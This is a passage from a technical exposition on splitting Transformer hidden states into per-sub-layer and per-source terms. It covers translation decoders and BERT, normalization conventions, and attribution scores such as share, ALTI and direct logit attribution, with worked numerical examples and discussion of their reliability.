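In the numerical example, suppose that the cross-attention output $(1, -3, -1, 3)$ is the sum of $(2, -2, -2, 2)$ from *gesehen* and $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$ from *habe*. After both go through two normalizations, the term $s$ is $(0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$ from *gesehen* plus $(-0.25, -0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ from *habe*.

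The output bias $b_O$ belongs to no single head, so splitting by head requires deciding where to put it. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) divides it equally among the heads. The five-term sum already includes the bias in $c$, so it does not need to be divided.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the split by source position on German-English translation. Using forced decoding, they linked each English word to the German word whose vector, summed over the heads of a layer, was longest. In the second of six layers, the alignment error rate was 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for raw attention weights. The word-alignment programs fast_align and GIZA++ had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. In four of five training runs, the single head with the longest vectors did about as well as its whole layer. In the fifth, its error rate was 77.5%.

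These good alignments are for the word the decoder has just read, while cross-attention in later layers corresponds to the word it is about to write. At the position of *have*, we expect the early layers to draw mostly on *habe* and the later ones on *gesehen*. The vector $s_j$ sums over all layers, so it can be large for both German words, for different reasons. The sum also weights the layers unequally. In a six-layer post-norm decoder, the cross-attention output of layer 2 goes through 14 normalizations, and that of layer 5 goes through five. A researcher who wants to know which German word the model is translating should look at the layers separately before summing them.

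An encoder layer has the same two sub-layers as a BERT layer, so the four-term formula applies to the encoder's vectors:

$$e_j = i_j^{\text{enc}} + h_j^{\text{enc}} + f_j^{\text{enc}} + c_j^{\text{enc}}$$

Substituting this into the formula for $s_j$ splits each source position into four parts. For *gesehen*, these come directly from its embedding, from encoder self-attention over the whole sentence, from the encoder's feed-forward sub-layers, and from the encoder's biases and means. With seven source tokens, eight heads and six decoder layers, $s$ now consists of 1,344 vectors.

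The last of the four parts, the encoder biases, doesn't come from the German sentence, but it counts as part of $s$ by definition because cross-attention copies it into the decoder. $s$ would therefore usually be nonzero even if the encoder's output contained only biases. The encoder's attention part can be split further by position, but its input vectors already include feed-forward outputs from lower layers. Tracing those outputs back to single words would require an extra assumption about the nonlinear function.

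### Where the subtracted mean goes

The formula above puts the subtracted mean into $c$. Centring each vector separately gives the same total, but the terms can differ greatly.

In the worked example, all the means were zero. If we add 8 to every component of the embedding, it becomes $(10, 8, 6, 8)$. The first normalization then subtracts a mean of 8, and everything after that, including the final vector, is unchanged. With the means in $c$, the input term $i$ is now $(1.25, 1, 0.75, 1)$ and the bias term $c$ is $(-1, -1, -1, -1)$. If we instead subtract each vector's own mean from it, $i$ is $(0.25, 0, -0.25, 0)$ and $c$ is zero, as before. The length of $i$ is 2.03 under the first convention and 0.35 under the second, although the model and its output are identical.

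Mickus and Vázquez keep the means in $c$, as the 2022 work on BERT does. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues instead centre each vector separately in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), and call this rule a distributive law for layer normalization. Ferrando and colleagues adopted the rule for translation models and also centre the attention output bias.

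*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives the means their own term, separate from the biases. This seems the best choice for interpreting $c$, because without the means the bias term can change only through its scale factors, and it is clear how much of the rest comes from the means. It does not solve the problem for $i$, $t$, $s$ and $f$, because each still contains a constant shift that the separate term cancels.

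A reason to subtract the mean from every vector when comparing lengths is that a shift with no effect on the output then doesn't make a term longer. The choice matters less for the dot product with the final vector. In the example, the product is 0.5 for both versions of $i$, because the components of the final vector sum to zero and an equal shift in all components of $i$ therefore cancels out. This holds exactly only if the gains are all equal and the last bias is zero, which is rarely the case in a trained model.

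*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) applies the same centring to the vector that enters a pre-norm model, splitting the first normalized vector into a part for the word, a part for its position and a bias. The input term $i$ of a translation decoder can be split in the same way. According to the paper, its split is approximate because the word and the position still share a standard deviation, while Kobayashi and colleagues call their version exact.

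### Other normalization layouts

In a pre-norm model, the five groups stay the same, but all terms share the factor $g_f/\sigma_f$ and $c$ includes only one mean. If the raw vectors in the table came from a pre-norm decoder, they would add up to $(4, 2, -4, -2)$, with a standard deviation of 3.16. Dividing them all by 3.16 gives $s$ and $f$ the same length, 1.41. In the post-norm version, $f$ was twice as long as $s$, so that difference came entirely from where the normalization is placed.

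In pre-norm models, the input to self-attention includes the bias of the internal normalization just before it. Because the attention weights sum to 1, this bias adds a constant vector to the output. One can move that constant to $c$ or leave it in $t$, and researchers should state which they chose.

The chess network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* is post-norm, but it multiplies the stream by about 2.34 before adding each sub-layer's output. The network has 30 sub-layers, so this factor appears 30 times in the formula for $i$ and $30-k$ times in the formula for the output of sub-layer $k$. The factor makes early terms shrink more slowly. If the stream and the new output are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, and the gains are 1, older terms lose 8% of their length at each step, compared with 29% in an ordinary post-norm model. Leaving the factor out of the formulas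 would make the early terms far too small, and the sum would fail the check.

### Decoders with merged attention

The split into $t$ and $s$ assumes that self-attention and cross-attention are separate sub-layers. Google DeepMind's T5Gemma 2, an encoder-decoder family released in December 2025, combines them. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder with "merged attention", a single sub-layer that reads the prefix and the encoder's output together. The models are general-purpose and also accept images, but the researchers tested them on translation too. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) uses T5Gemma 2 as one of its test models.

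Merged attention puts the decoder's vectors and the encoder's vectors into one list, and computes keys and values for the whole list with the same matrices. One softmax then covers all positions. With $x_q$ for the prefix vectors up to the current position $p$, the output is

$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h \Big( \sum_{q=0}^{p} \alpha_{q}^{h}\, W_V^h x_q + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \tilde\alpha_{j}^{h}\, W_V^h e_j \Big), \qquad \sum_{q=0}^{p} \alpha_q^h + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \tilde\alpha_j^h = 1$$

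Zhang and colleagues wanted to save parameters and to make the decoder more like Gemma 3, the decoder-only model whose weights they started from. In a test on an earlier model with about 5.6 billion parameters, merging self-attention and cross-attention saved 6.5% of the parameters and lowered the average benchmark score from 47.8 to 47.5. They also tried keeping cross-attention separate but using it in only one of every six decoder layers, which lowered the score to 46.5. The five-term sum would still hold for that design, with fewer vectors in $s$.

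It is better to define $t$ and $s$ by the positions that attention reads from than by sub-layer, because this definition also works for a merged decoder. Grouping strictly by sub-layer gives a merged decoder only one attention term, as in BERT, but the formula for $o$ already has one part from the prefix positions and one from the encoder positions. Using these parts as the two terms keeps the sum exact when the weights are fixed. The terms for an ordinary decoder stay the same, because its self-attention reads only prefix positions and its cross-attention reads only encoder positions.

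The terms mean something slightly different in a merged decoder, because the German sentence and the English prefix share a total attention weight of 1. The earlier head gives scores of 3 to *gesehen*, 1 to *Hund* and 0 to the other five German tokens. If it also gives 2 to *have* and 0 to *I* and the start marker, the weight of *gesehen* drops from 0.72 to 0.54, and the German sentence gets 0.75 in total, whereas in an ordinary decoder it always gets 1. A longer prefix can therefore make $s$ smaller by taking up attention, even if the head's scores for the German tokens stay the same.

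The competition also affects value biases, in models that have them. A merged head still passes on one copy of its value bias, but the encoder positions account for only 0.75 of it in this example, and that fraction changes with every prediction. The whole bias therefore has to go to $c$, or $s$ and $t$ will each contain a varying amount of it. T5Gemma 2 doesn't have this problem, because the attention equations that Zhang and colleagues give have no biases. Its normalization, RMSNorm, doesn't subtract a mean, so there is no mean to assign to a term either.

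The same definition works for decoder-only language models. There the German sentence is part of the prompt, and the same self-attention sub-layer attends to both the prompt and the translation so far. One can still sum the contributions from the German and English positions separately. However, each layer also updates the German vectors, so $s$ draws on a different version of the German sentence in every layer rather than on the fixed output of a separate encoder.

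## Measuring how much a term matters

A term is a vector of several hundred numbers, so researchers must reduce it to a single number to judge its size. They do this in several ways, which can give different results. In the earlier four-number example, the cross-attention term $s$ has the second-largest value on one score and the only negative value on another.

### Norm ratio, cosine and share

Let $z$ be one term and $x$ the whole final vector. For translation decoders, Mickus and Vázquez used two scores. The norm ratio compares lengths, and the cosine compares directions:

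$$\mathrm{nr}(z) = \frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}, \qquad \cos(z) = \frac{z \cdot x}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

For BERT, Mickus and colleagues had combined length and direction in one score, the share:

$$\mathrm{share}(z) = \frac{z \cdot x}{\lVert x\rVert^2} = \mathrm{nr}(z)\,\cos(z)$$

The second equality holds because the length of $z$ cancels when we multiply the two fractions. Unlike the norm ratios and cosines, the shares of all terms always sum to 1, because the dot products $z \cdot x$ add up to $x \cdot x$, the squared length of $x$.

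In the example, the final vector is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, with length 2, and the bias term is zero. The other four terms score as follows:

| Term | Norm ratio | Cosine | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ (input) | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.125 |
| $t$ (self-attention) | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.125 |
| $s$ (cross-attention) | 0.56 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| $f$ (feed-forward) | 1.12 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

$s$ is about three times as long as $i$ or $t$. Its share is negative because it points partly away from the final vector. The feed-forward term has a share of exactly 1, even though it isn't the whole vector, because the shares of $i$ and $t$ happen to offset that of $s$.

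### Negative shares and cancellation

Writing $x$ as the sum of its terms shows where a negative share comes from:

$$\mathrm{share}(z)\,\lVert x\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + \sum_{z' \neq z} z \cdot z'$$

A term's squared length is always positive, so its share is negative only when the term opposes the other terms strongly enough to outweigh that squared length. For $s$, the squared length is 1.25, and the dot products with $i$, $t$ and $f$ are 0.125, −0.375 and −2. The total is −1, and dividing by 4 gives a share of −0.25. Most of the opposition is between $s$ and the feed-forward term $f$. Subtracting $s$ without rescaling would leave a vector that reaches 25% further in the direction of $x$.

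By convention, the dot product of $s$ and $f$ lowers both of their shares by the same amount. The feed-forward sub-layer runs after cross-attention and reads its output, so it may have learned to remove part of that output, but we can't tell from the shares which term is correcting the other.

Terms can also cancel in directions that are absent from the final vector $x$. Suppose we add $(10, -10, 0, 0)$ to $s$ and subtract it from $f$. The sum stays the same. Both shares also stay the same, because the added vector is perpendicular to $x$. But the norm ratio of $s$ rises from 0.56 to 7.4, and that of $f$ from 1.12 to 7.5. In general, the other terms must cancel the part of a term that is perpendicular to $x$. This part has length $\sqrt{\mathrm{nr}^2 - \mathrm{share}^2}$ relative to the length of $x$, so we can compute how much cancels from the two scores.

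This happens in trained models. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) tracked the output of one attention head in the first layer of GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They used the projection ratio, a measure similar to the share that divides by the squared length of the head's own output and so estimates how much of that output remains in the residual stream. Over 300 texts, the median ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after attention in the third. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to the first head's output and together removed about 91% of it. When the researchers subtracted that output from the input to these heads' values, without changing their attention weights, the ratio stayed at 0.91. This shows that the later heads wrote in the opposite direction because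 they had read the first head's output, not by coincidence.

Summing outputs by sub-layer type can hide this kind of erasure. All seven heads belong to self-attention, so their outputs would cancel inside the attention term in a decomposition like BERT's. The same could happen inside $t$ or $s$ in a translation decoder, so a small norm ratio for either term doesn't rule out large outputs in individual layers.

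Later work measures the length and direction of individual sub-layer outputs in large models. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared each sub-layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B with the residual stream just before the output was added, using ten school-level mathematics problems. They interpreted a cosine near zero between the two as adding a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing features, and a positive one as strengthening them. After a brief positive phase near the bottom, most layers in the first half tended to erase features. Around the middle, the cosine changed sign and the outputs became much shorter relative to the stream. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this change of sign to measure how many layers a model effectively uses.

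Csordás and colleagues give two reasons to interpret cosines cautiously. Models probably store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap and a cosine of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a sub-layer has added a new feature. And if a sub-layer erases one feature while writing another, the cosine shows only the erasure. Their cosines also differ from those in the table above because they leave the sub-layer's own output out of the comparison vector. A term orthogonal to all the others would score zero on their measure, but its cosine with the final vector is positive and equals its norm ratio, because the final vector includes that term.

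### The ALTI distance score

A different approach is to ask how close a term comes to the whole vector. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, did this for encoder-only models such as BERT. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), takes the output $y$ of one attention sub-layer after the residual connection and normalization, and splits it into one vector $T_j$ per input token, plus biases. It then measures the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences in all components:

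$$d_j = \lVert y - T_j \rVert_1, \qquad \mathrm{score}_j = \frac{\max(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - d_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - d_k)}$$

A token that adds nothing has $T_j = 0$, which is at distance $\lVert y\rVert_1$ from $y$, so its score is zero. The formula also gives zero to every vector farther from $y$ than that.

Kobayashi and colleagues used length alone, but Ferrando and colleagues had two reasons not to. First, the output vectors of these models point in similar directions, while the vectors $T_j$ are much more spread out, especially in the lower layers, so two vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how well they match the output. Second, a few dimensions have very large values, and these get most of the weight in the ordinary length because it squares each component, which the Manhattan distance does not do.

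ALTI is meant for tokens, but we can also apply its formula to the terms in our example. The distances from $i$, $t$, $s$ and $f$ to the final vector are 3.5, 3.5, 5 and 2, and the final vector's Manhattan length is 4. This gives $i$ and $t$ 17% each, $f$ 67% and $s$ 0%, because clipping turns the value of −1 for $s$ into 0.

With clipping, the scores are nonnegative fractions that sum to 1, so they can replace attention weights in the calculation that traces each output back to the input tokens by multiplying the layers' score matrices. However, a vector that opposes the output gets the same score as one that is absent. The score also falls when a vector overshoots the output. A term equal to $2x$ has a share of 2 but an ALTI score of zero, because it is as far from $x$ as the zero vector is. In the version of the example with $(10, -10, 0, 0)$ moved between terms, $s$ and $f$ both score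 zero and the two shortest terms get 50% each.

Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI with gradient-based methods on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They deleted the words that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class dropped. They also kept only those words and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. ALTI did better for every model and dataset. This supports using ALTI to rank input words, but the experiments didn't test the distance formula on sums grouped by sub-layer.

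ALTI also leaves out the feed-forward sub-layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposed an alternative score, Value Zeroing, that covers the whole encoder layer. Ferrando and colleagues kept the distance formula when they extended ALTI to translation models.

### Shares in BERT

Mickus and colleagues computed the four shares at every layer of BERT-base, using 10,000 English sentences from the European Parliament. The input term dominates at the bottom of the network, but its share falls quickly, to 0.045 at the last layer. The attention term never averages above 0.3, while the feed-forward term has 0.4 or more at most layers. The bias term has the largest share at layer 11 and up to 23% at the output.

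In 2022 this challenged a literature that explained Transformers mostly through attention. Mickus and colleagues asked whether attention alone could explain these models if it accounted for only 30% of the final vector. The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Part of the gap may come from the unequal rescaling of terms in post-norm models such as BERT. The feed-forward sub-layers also take attention's output as part of their input. If attention supplies the one fact that a feed-forward sub-layer needs to produce a long vector, all of that vector still counts toward the share of $f$.

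Shares also change with further training. The researchers compared BERT with one version trained to find names in text and another trained to answer questions. In both, the input and bias terms had much lower shares than in the original. The attention shares correlated least with those of the original model, even though $f$ was still the largest term.

### Splitting a word's score

All the scores so far compare a term with the final vector, but a translation model uses that vector to choose a word. A word's score, also called its logit, is the dot product of its row $w$ in the output matrix with the final vector, so it splits in the same way as the vector does:

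$$w \cdot x_{\text{final}} = w \cdot i + w \cdot t + w \cdot s + w \cdot f + w \cdot c$$

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. The share uses the same calculation but replaces the word's row with the final vector divided by its squared length.

Suppose the output matrix has the row $(3, 1, -1, 1)$ for *seen* and $(1, 2, 1, 1)$ for *eaten*, another participle that could follow *I have* (both rows are invented). The terms in the example then give:

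| Term | *seen* | *eaten* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| $t$ | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| $s$ | 1.00 | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| $f$ | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

A lead of 3 points makes *seen* about 20 times as probable as *eaten*. More than half of that lead comes from cross-attention, even though its share is negative, so a negative share doesn't mean that a term lowers the chosen word's lead. The feed-forward term has a share of 1, but it adds little to the lead because it raises both words' scores by similar amounts.

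The difference column is the safest to interpret, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and colleagues remove any such shared amount by subtracting the average row of the output matrix from the word's own row. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) instead compares two words, which also cancels whatever is added equally to all scores. In one example, the language model Qwen3.5-2B has to name the next action after a text in which a source has not been checked yet, and the method splits the amount by which *verify* outscores *assume* by component.

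Neither correction determines which term should include the mean that layer normalization subtracts. Moving the mean from $c$ to another term changes both terms' word scores unless a row's entries sum to zero.

Terms may make sense only in combination. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two attention heads to read two names, then one of them again, and output the other. The model solves the task perfectly. The first head's output points mostly along the sum of the two names' directions. The second head's output points mostly along the correct name's direction minus the wrong one's, but also partly along the sum. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the wrong name. The first head supplies part of the correct name's score, although on its own it hardly distinguishes between the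 names.

### Predicting words and meanings from single terms

The accuracies given earlier for BERT's feed-forward and bias terms come from a larger test, in which Mickus and colleagues compared all combinations of terms on BERT's own training task. They chose 15% of the word pieces in their sample, hid most of them, and had the model recover the originals. Then they gave BERT's output layer only some of the terms. They also trained new classifiers on the same vectors, five for each combination, to find out what someone could recover without relying on BERT's own output layer. The table gives the percentage of word pieces recovered:

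| Vector | BERT's own output layer | New classifier (average) |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ | 3.08 | 15.06 |
| $h$ (attention) | 39.64 | 49.28 |
| $f$ | 1.36 | 53.77 |
| $c$ | 4.44 | 9.72 |
| $h + f$ | 22.20 | 55.51 |
| $f + c$ | 48.78 | 53.69 |
| All four | 57.33 | 55.69 |

Of the single terms, the feed-forward term $f$ gives the highest accuracy with a new classifier, yet adding it to the attention term cuts the accuracy of BERT's own output layer from about 40% to 22%. That layer was trained on vectors that include $c$, which probably cancels a large offset in $f$. A new classifier can learn to subtract the offset. So a low score from the model's own output layer doesn't show that a term lacks information about the word.

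A term's share of the output is a poor guide to how many words a classifier can recover from it. In BERT, the bias term makes up as much as 23% of the output and the input term 4.5%, yet a classifier recovers more words from the input term.

The ranking also depends on the task. For word-sense disambiguation (deciding, for example, whether *bank* refers to money or a river), the researchers compared each word's vector with its five nearest neighbours among other uses of the same word. Using the attention term alone gave the right sense 64.1% of the time, and using the feed-forward term alone gave it 62.5% of the time. The input and bias terms both scored below the 57% achieved by always choosing the most frequent sense. With trained classifiers, accuracy was 66.7% for attention, 64.6% for feed-forward and 66.0% for the complete vector, so leaving out the feed-forward term helped slightly.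 These gaps are small but several times larger than the variation between runs. In a third task, finding names in social media text, attention again did slightly better than feed-forward, but the runs varied too much to rank the terms with confidence.

Most of these classifiers also agreed on individual words. The attention and feed-forward terms therefore seem to contain much of the same information, and the tests don't clearly assign BERT's knowledge to one or the other.

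### How reliable these readings are

A word score counts only what a component adds directly to the final vector. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates small Transformers into readable programs, warns that this can produce "illusory" interpretations. If a component acts mainly through a later attention head, its output must first pass through that head's matrices, so applying the output matrix directly shows only a side effect. Other components matter because they change where a later head attends. In our translation decoder, self-attention in layer 2 might help cross-attention in layer 5 find *gesehen*. That help would appear in $s$ but not in the word scores of $t$.

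Janiak and colleagues built cases where direct logit attribution is clearly misleading. They looked for words whose rows in the output matrix align with the output of an early head, which later heads erase. One such word is *bottom*, so they wrote a sentence about a cupboard with something on the top or on the *bottom*. Direct logit attribution showed the early head favouring *bottom* over *top*. But the head favoured *bottom* just as much when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so this preference can't have depended on the sentence. On each prompt, four other heads with high scores did respond strongly to the same replacement. Across ordinary text, the scores of the early head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70, so the later heads remove much of what the early head seems to contribute.

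*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the method on two reward models, which rate how good a chatbot's answer is. A reward model's rating is the dot product of its final vector with one learned vector, so each sub-layer's contribution to the rating is a single number. Nadaf took pairs of better and worse answers, replaced each of the 64 sub-layers' outputs on the better answer with its output on the worse one, and recomputed the rating. The sizes of the contributions did not predict the sizes of these effects, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. On one pair, the last feed-forward sub-layer had the largest contribution, but replacing its output had almost no effect, while replacing the output of the first feed-forward sub-layer changed the rating most.

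This result rests on six answer pairs, three per model, so the exact correlations mean little. Some disagreement is also expected, because a change in the first layer affects every layer above it, while the contribution counts only what the first layer adds directly to the final representation. The same problem can affect any sum over all layers, such as the five terms of a translation decoder, because it includes both early and late outputs.

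Even the direct part of a word score only approximates the effect of removing a term, because removal also changes the final normalization. This change caused the 49% error that Baroni and colleagues found for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The error was 58% in a control model that had the same extra training but kept its normalization, so the training alone did not make the readings more accurate.

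*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) also found a gap between the model's own output matrix and a trained classifier in three newer multimodal models. The output matrix revealed almost no sign of the correct answer at any intermediate layer, yet trained classifiers decoded a signal about misleading inputs with 83% to 99% accuracy. As Barez and colleagues point out, applying the output matrix to a vector from the middle of the network assumes that the vector already has the format the output layer expects.

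Trained classifiers have the opposite weakness, since they can learn to use information that the model never uses. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) therefore uses the model's own output matrix, though it acknowledges that this tests only one fixed projection. The paper finds that this projection predicts well where steering works, meaning where adding a vector to the stream changes the model's behaviour. The output matrix can therefore be informative about interventions even though it misses much of what a vector contains.

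### Choosing a score

The difference in word scores is the most direct measure of whether the German sentence or the prefix made the model prefer *seen* to *eaten*, but it describes only the last step. The share is better for finding which terms make up the final vector, when no particular word is in question. ALTI's score is better suited to tracing tokens through many layers, where negative values would be awkward.

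The norm ratio is most useful for ruling terms out. A share's absolute value cannot exceed the norm ratio, and a word score cannot exceed the length of the term times the length of the word's row. A very short term therefore adds little to the final vector or to any word's score, although it may still have influenced later sub-layers. Other terms may cancel a long term almost completely, so its length alone doesn't show that it mattered.

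## Which sub-layer wrote it and which text it came from

Only cross-attention reads the German sentence, so the cross-attention term $s$ could be treated as the source's part of the final vector, and the self-attention term $t$ as the prefix's part. In 2020, Yang and colleagues labelled the decoder in much the same way, calling self-attention the "Target Exploitation Module", cross-attention the "Source Exploitation Module", and everything else, including the feed-forward sub-layers, the "Information Fusion Module".

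The labels describe the bottom layer well, but from layer 2 up, self-attention also carries information from German words. Suppose cross-attention in layer 1 added a vector from *gesehen* to the stream at *I*, and a self-attention head in layer 2 gives *I* a weight of 0.6 when computing its output at *have*. The head multiplies that vector by its own matrix, scales the result by 0.6, and adds it to the stream at *have*. The sub-layer-wise sum counts this contribution in $t$, although it comes from a German word.

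The feed-forward term $f$ cannot be attributed to either text alone, because every feed-forward sub-layer takes in a mixture of both. One fixed matrix per sub-layer could separate the mixture only if these sub-layers were nearly linear, and regressions by Mickus and colleagues showed that they are not in BERT. The researchers point out that the nonlinearity keeps the model from collapsing into a weighted sum of word embeddings, so it would be surprising if training had made it irrelevant.

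The prefix also determines, through the queries, how much weight cross-attention gives each German word. If the longer prefix *I have seen the* swaps the earlier weights of *gesehen* (0.72) and *Hund* (0.10), the head's output changes by 0.62 times the difference between the two words' value vectors. This change appears entirely in $s$, even though the prefix caused it.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that cross-attention relies mainly on uninformative source tokens, and that models attend to these tokens to regulate how much the source and the prefix contribute. For example, a head that puts its weight on a token with a short value vector adds little to $s$.

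### Following the two texts through the decoder

A token-wise decomposition groups vectors by the text they trace back to, whichever sub-layer wrote them. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, derived it for decoder-only language models, with one vector for each input token and one for the biases. Later that year, Mickus and Vázquez adapted it to translation decoders and merged the tokens into two groups:

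$$x_{\text{final}} = S + T + C$$

$S$ traces back to the source, $T$ to the target prefix, and $C$ to the biases and other constants.

We can compute the three terms from the bottom up. Let $r_{k,p}$ be the stream at position $p$ after sub-layer $k$ of a post-norm decoder. We write it as the sum $S_{k,p} + T_{k,p} + C_{k,p}$. Before the first sub-layer, the stream contains only the prefix, so $T_{0,p} = r_{0,p}$ and the other two terms are zero. Each sub-layer then adds an update to each term, and we mark these updates with a dot.

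Self-attention with fixed weights treats all three terms alike. With $M^h = W_O^h W_V^h$ for the matrix of head $h$, and $\beta_k$ for the constant part of the sub-layer's output,

$$\dot S_{k,p} = \sum_h \sum_{q \le p} \alpha_{pq}^h M^h S_{k-1,q}, \qquad \dot T_{k,p} = \sum_h \sum_{q \le p} \alpha_{pq}^h M^h T_{k-1,q}, \qquad \dot C_{k,p} = \sum_h \sum_{q \le p} \alpha_{pq}^h M^h C_{k-1,q} + \beta_k$$

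This solves the copying problem. When a head moves German material from *I* to *have*, the material stays in $S$.

Cross-attention adds only source vectors and its own constant:

$$\dot S_{k,p} = \sum_h \sum_{j} \alpha_{pj}^h M^h e_j, \qquad \dot T_{k,p} = 0, \qquad \dot C_{k,p} = \beta_k$$

The feed-forward sub-layer needs an extra step because its activation function $\phi$ is not linear. Let $u = W_1 r_{k-1,p} + b_1$ be the numbers that enter the activation function. Oh and Schuler replace the curve at each of these numbers with its tangent, a straight line with slope $\phi'(u)$ and intercept $\iota$:

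$$\phi(u) = \phi'(u) \odot u + \iota, \qquad \iota = \phi(u) - \phi'(u) \odot u$$

The tangent touches the curve at $u$, so this is exact for the current input. With the slopes on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, the sub-layer acts on the terms through the slope matrix $F = W_2 D W_1$:

$$\dot S_{k,p} = F S_{k-1,p}, \qquad \dot T_{k,p} = F T_{k-1,p}, \qquad \dot C_{k,p} = F C_{k-1,p} + W_2(D b_1 + \iota) + b_2$$

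The slopes, and therefore $F$, differ for every sentence and position. This lets the tangents reproduce BERT's feed-forward outputs perfectly, which a single linear map cannot do.

After each sub-layer, the residual connection and layer normalization update the totals:

$$S_{k,p} = \frac{g_k}{\sigma_{k,p}} \odot (S_{k-1,p} + \dot S_{k,p}), \qquad T_{k,p} = \frac{g_k}{\sigma_{k,p}} \odot (T_{k-1,p} + \dot T_{k,p})$$

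$$C_{k,p} = \frac{g_k}{\sigma_{k,p}} \odot (C_{k-1,p} + \dot C_{k,p} - m_{k,p}\mathbf{1}) + b_k$$

Mickus and Vázquez again keep the means in $C$, whereas Oh and Schuler centre every vector separately.

The formulas above correct three errors in the recursion that Mickus and Vázquez printed. The printed version leaves out the sum over heads, sums the cross-attention output over all positions instead of taking position $p$, and computes the slopes from the sub-layer's output instead of its input. With slopes from the wrong point, the three terms would not add up to the model's vector. Mickus and Vázquez's vectors passed the numerical check, so the mistakes are probably only in the printed formulas.

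### The example again

In the one-layer example, self-attention reads only the prefix, so $S$ is zero after the first normalization, and $T$ is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$. Cross-attention then adds $(1, -3, -1, 3)$ to $S$, and the second normalization halves both terms.

The feed-forward sub-layer turns its input $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ into $(1, 3, -1, -3)$. Suppose it does this with four neurons that use ReLU, the activation function $\max(0, \cdot)$. Their inputs are $x_1$, $-x_2$, $-x_3$ and $x_4$, which all equal 1 here, and their outputs are multiplied by 1, 3, −1 and −3 to give the four components. The slope matrix is then $\mathrm{diag}(1, -3, 1, -3)$, and there is no intercept.

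| | Source $S$ | Prefix $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the feed-forward sub-layer | (0.5, −1.5, −0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| Added by the feed-forward sub-layer | (0.5, 4.5, −0.5, −4.5) | (0.5, −1.5, −0.5, 1.5) |
| After the last normalization | (0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −1.5) | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) |

The two final vectors add up to $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, as they should. The source's share is 1 and the prefix's is 0, although the cross-attention term of the same vector had a share of −0.25.

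The difference comes from the feed-forward sub-layer, which reverses the sign of the second and fourth components of its input and triples them. Cross-attention's output opposes the final vector in exactly these components, so after the reversal its contribution points the same way as the final vector. The source's part of $f$ has a share of 1.25, which outweighs the −0.25 from $s$. For the prefix, $i$ and $t$ together have a share of 0.25, which the prefix's part of $f$ cancels. $T$ is still half as long as the final vector, but perpendicular to it.

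Both sums are correct. The sub-layer-wise sum is useful for finding which part of the network added something to the representation, for instance before altering that part, but it can't show whether the German sentence supported the prediction.

### What goes into the three terms

Like $s$, $S$ includes the encoder's biases. The sum doesn't separate individual German or English words. Mickus and Vázquez warn that a finer split would be harder to interpret, because the slopes come from a vector that already combines all the words.

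$C$ contains more than constants when the activation function is curved. With ReLU, the tangent always passes through the origin, so the intercepts are zero. The translation models of Mickus and Vázquez used swish, $\phi(u) = u\,\mathrm{sig}(u)$, where $\mathrm{sig}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Its intercept works out to

$$\iota = -u^2\,\mathrm{sig}(u)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sig}(u)\big)$$

This intercept lies between about −0.44 and 0 and depends on $u$, which depends on the German sentence and the prefix. The recursion still assigns every neuron's intercept to $C$, so part of $C$ changes with both texts.

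### Tracing language model predictions to words

Oh and Schuler used their version to measure how much each earlier word affects a language model's prediction of the next word. They subtracted a word's vector from the scores, applied the softmax again, and recorded how much the log-probability of the next word fell. The attention weights, slopes and standard deviations stay at their recorded values, so the method needs only one run of the model but doesn't show what the model would do if the word were missing.

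They applied the measure to a version of OPT, Meta's open language model, with about 125 million parameters. It correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient size, so it captures something different. For each of 162,882 predicted words, they took the most important earlier word and examined how the two were related. The best predictor of a large effect was how often the pair occurs together in ordinary text, as *wedding* and *groom* do. Grammatical links were the next best predictor, and whether the two words refer to the same thing added little.

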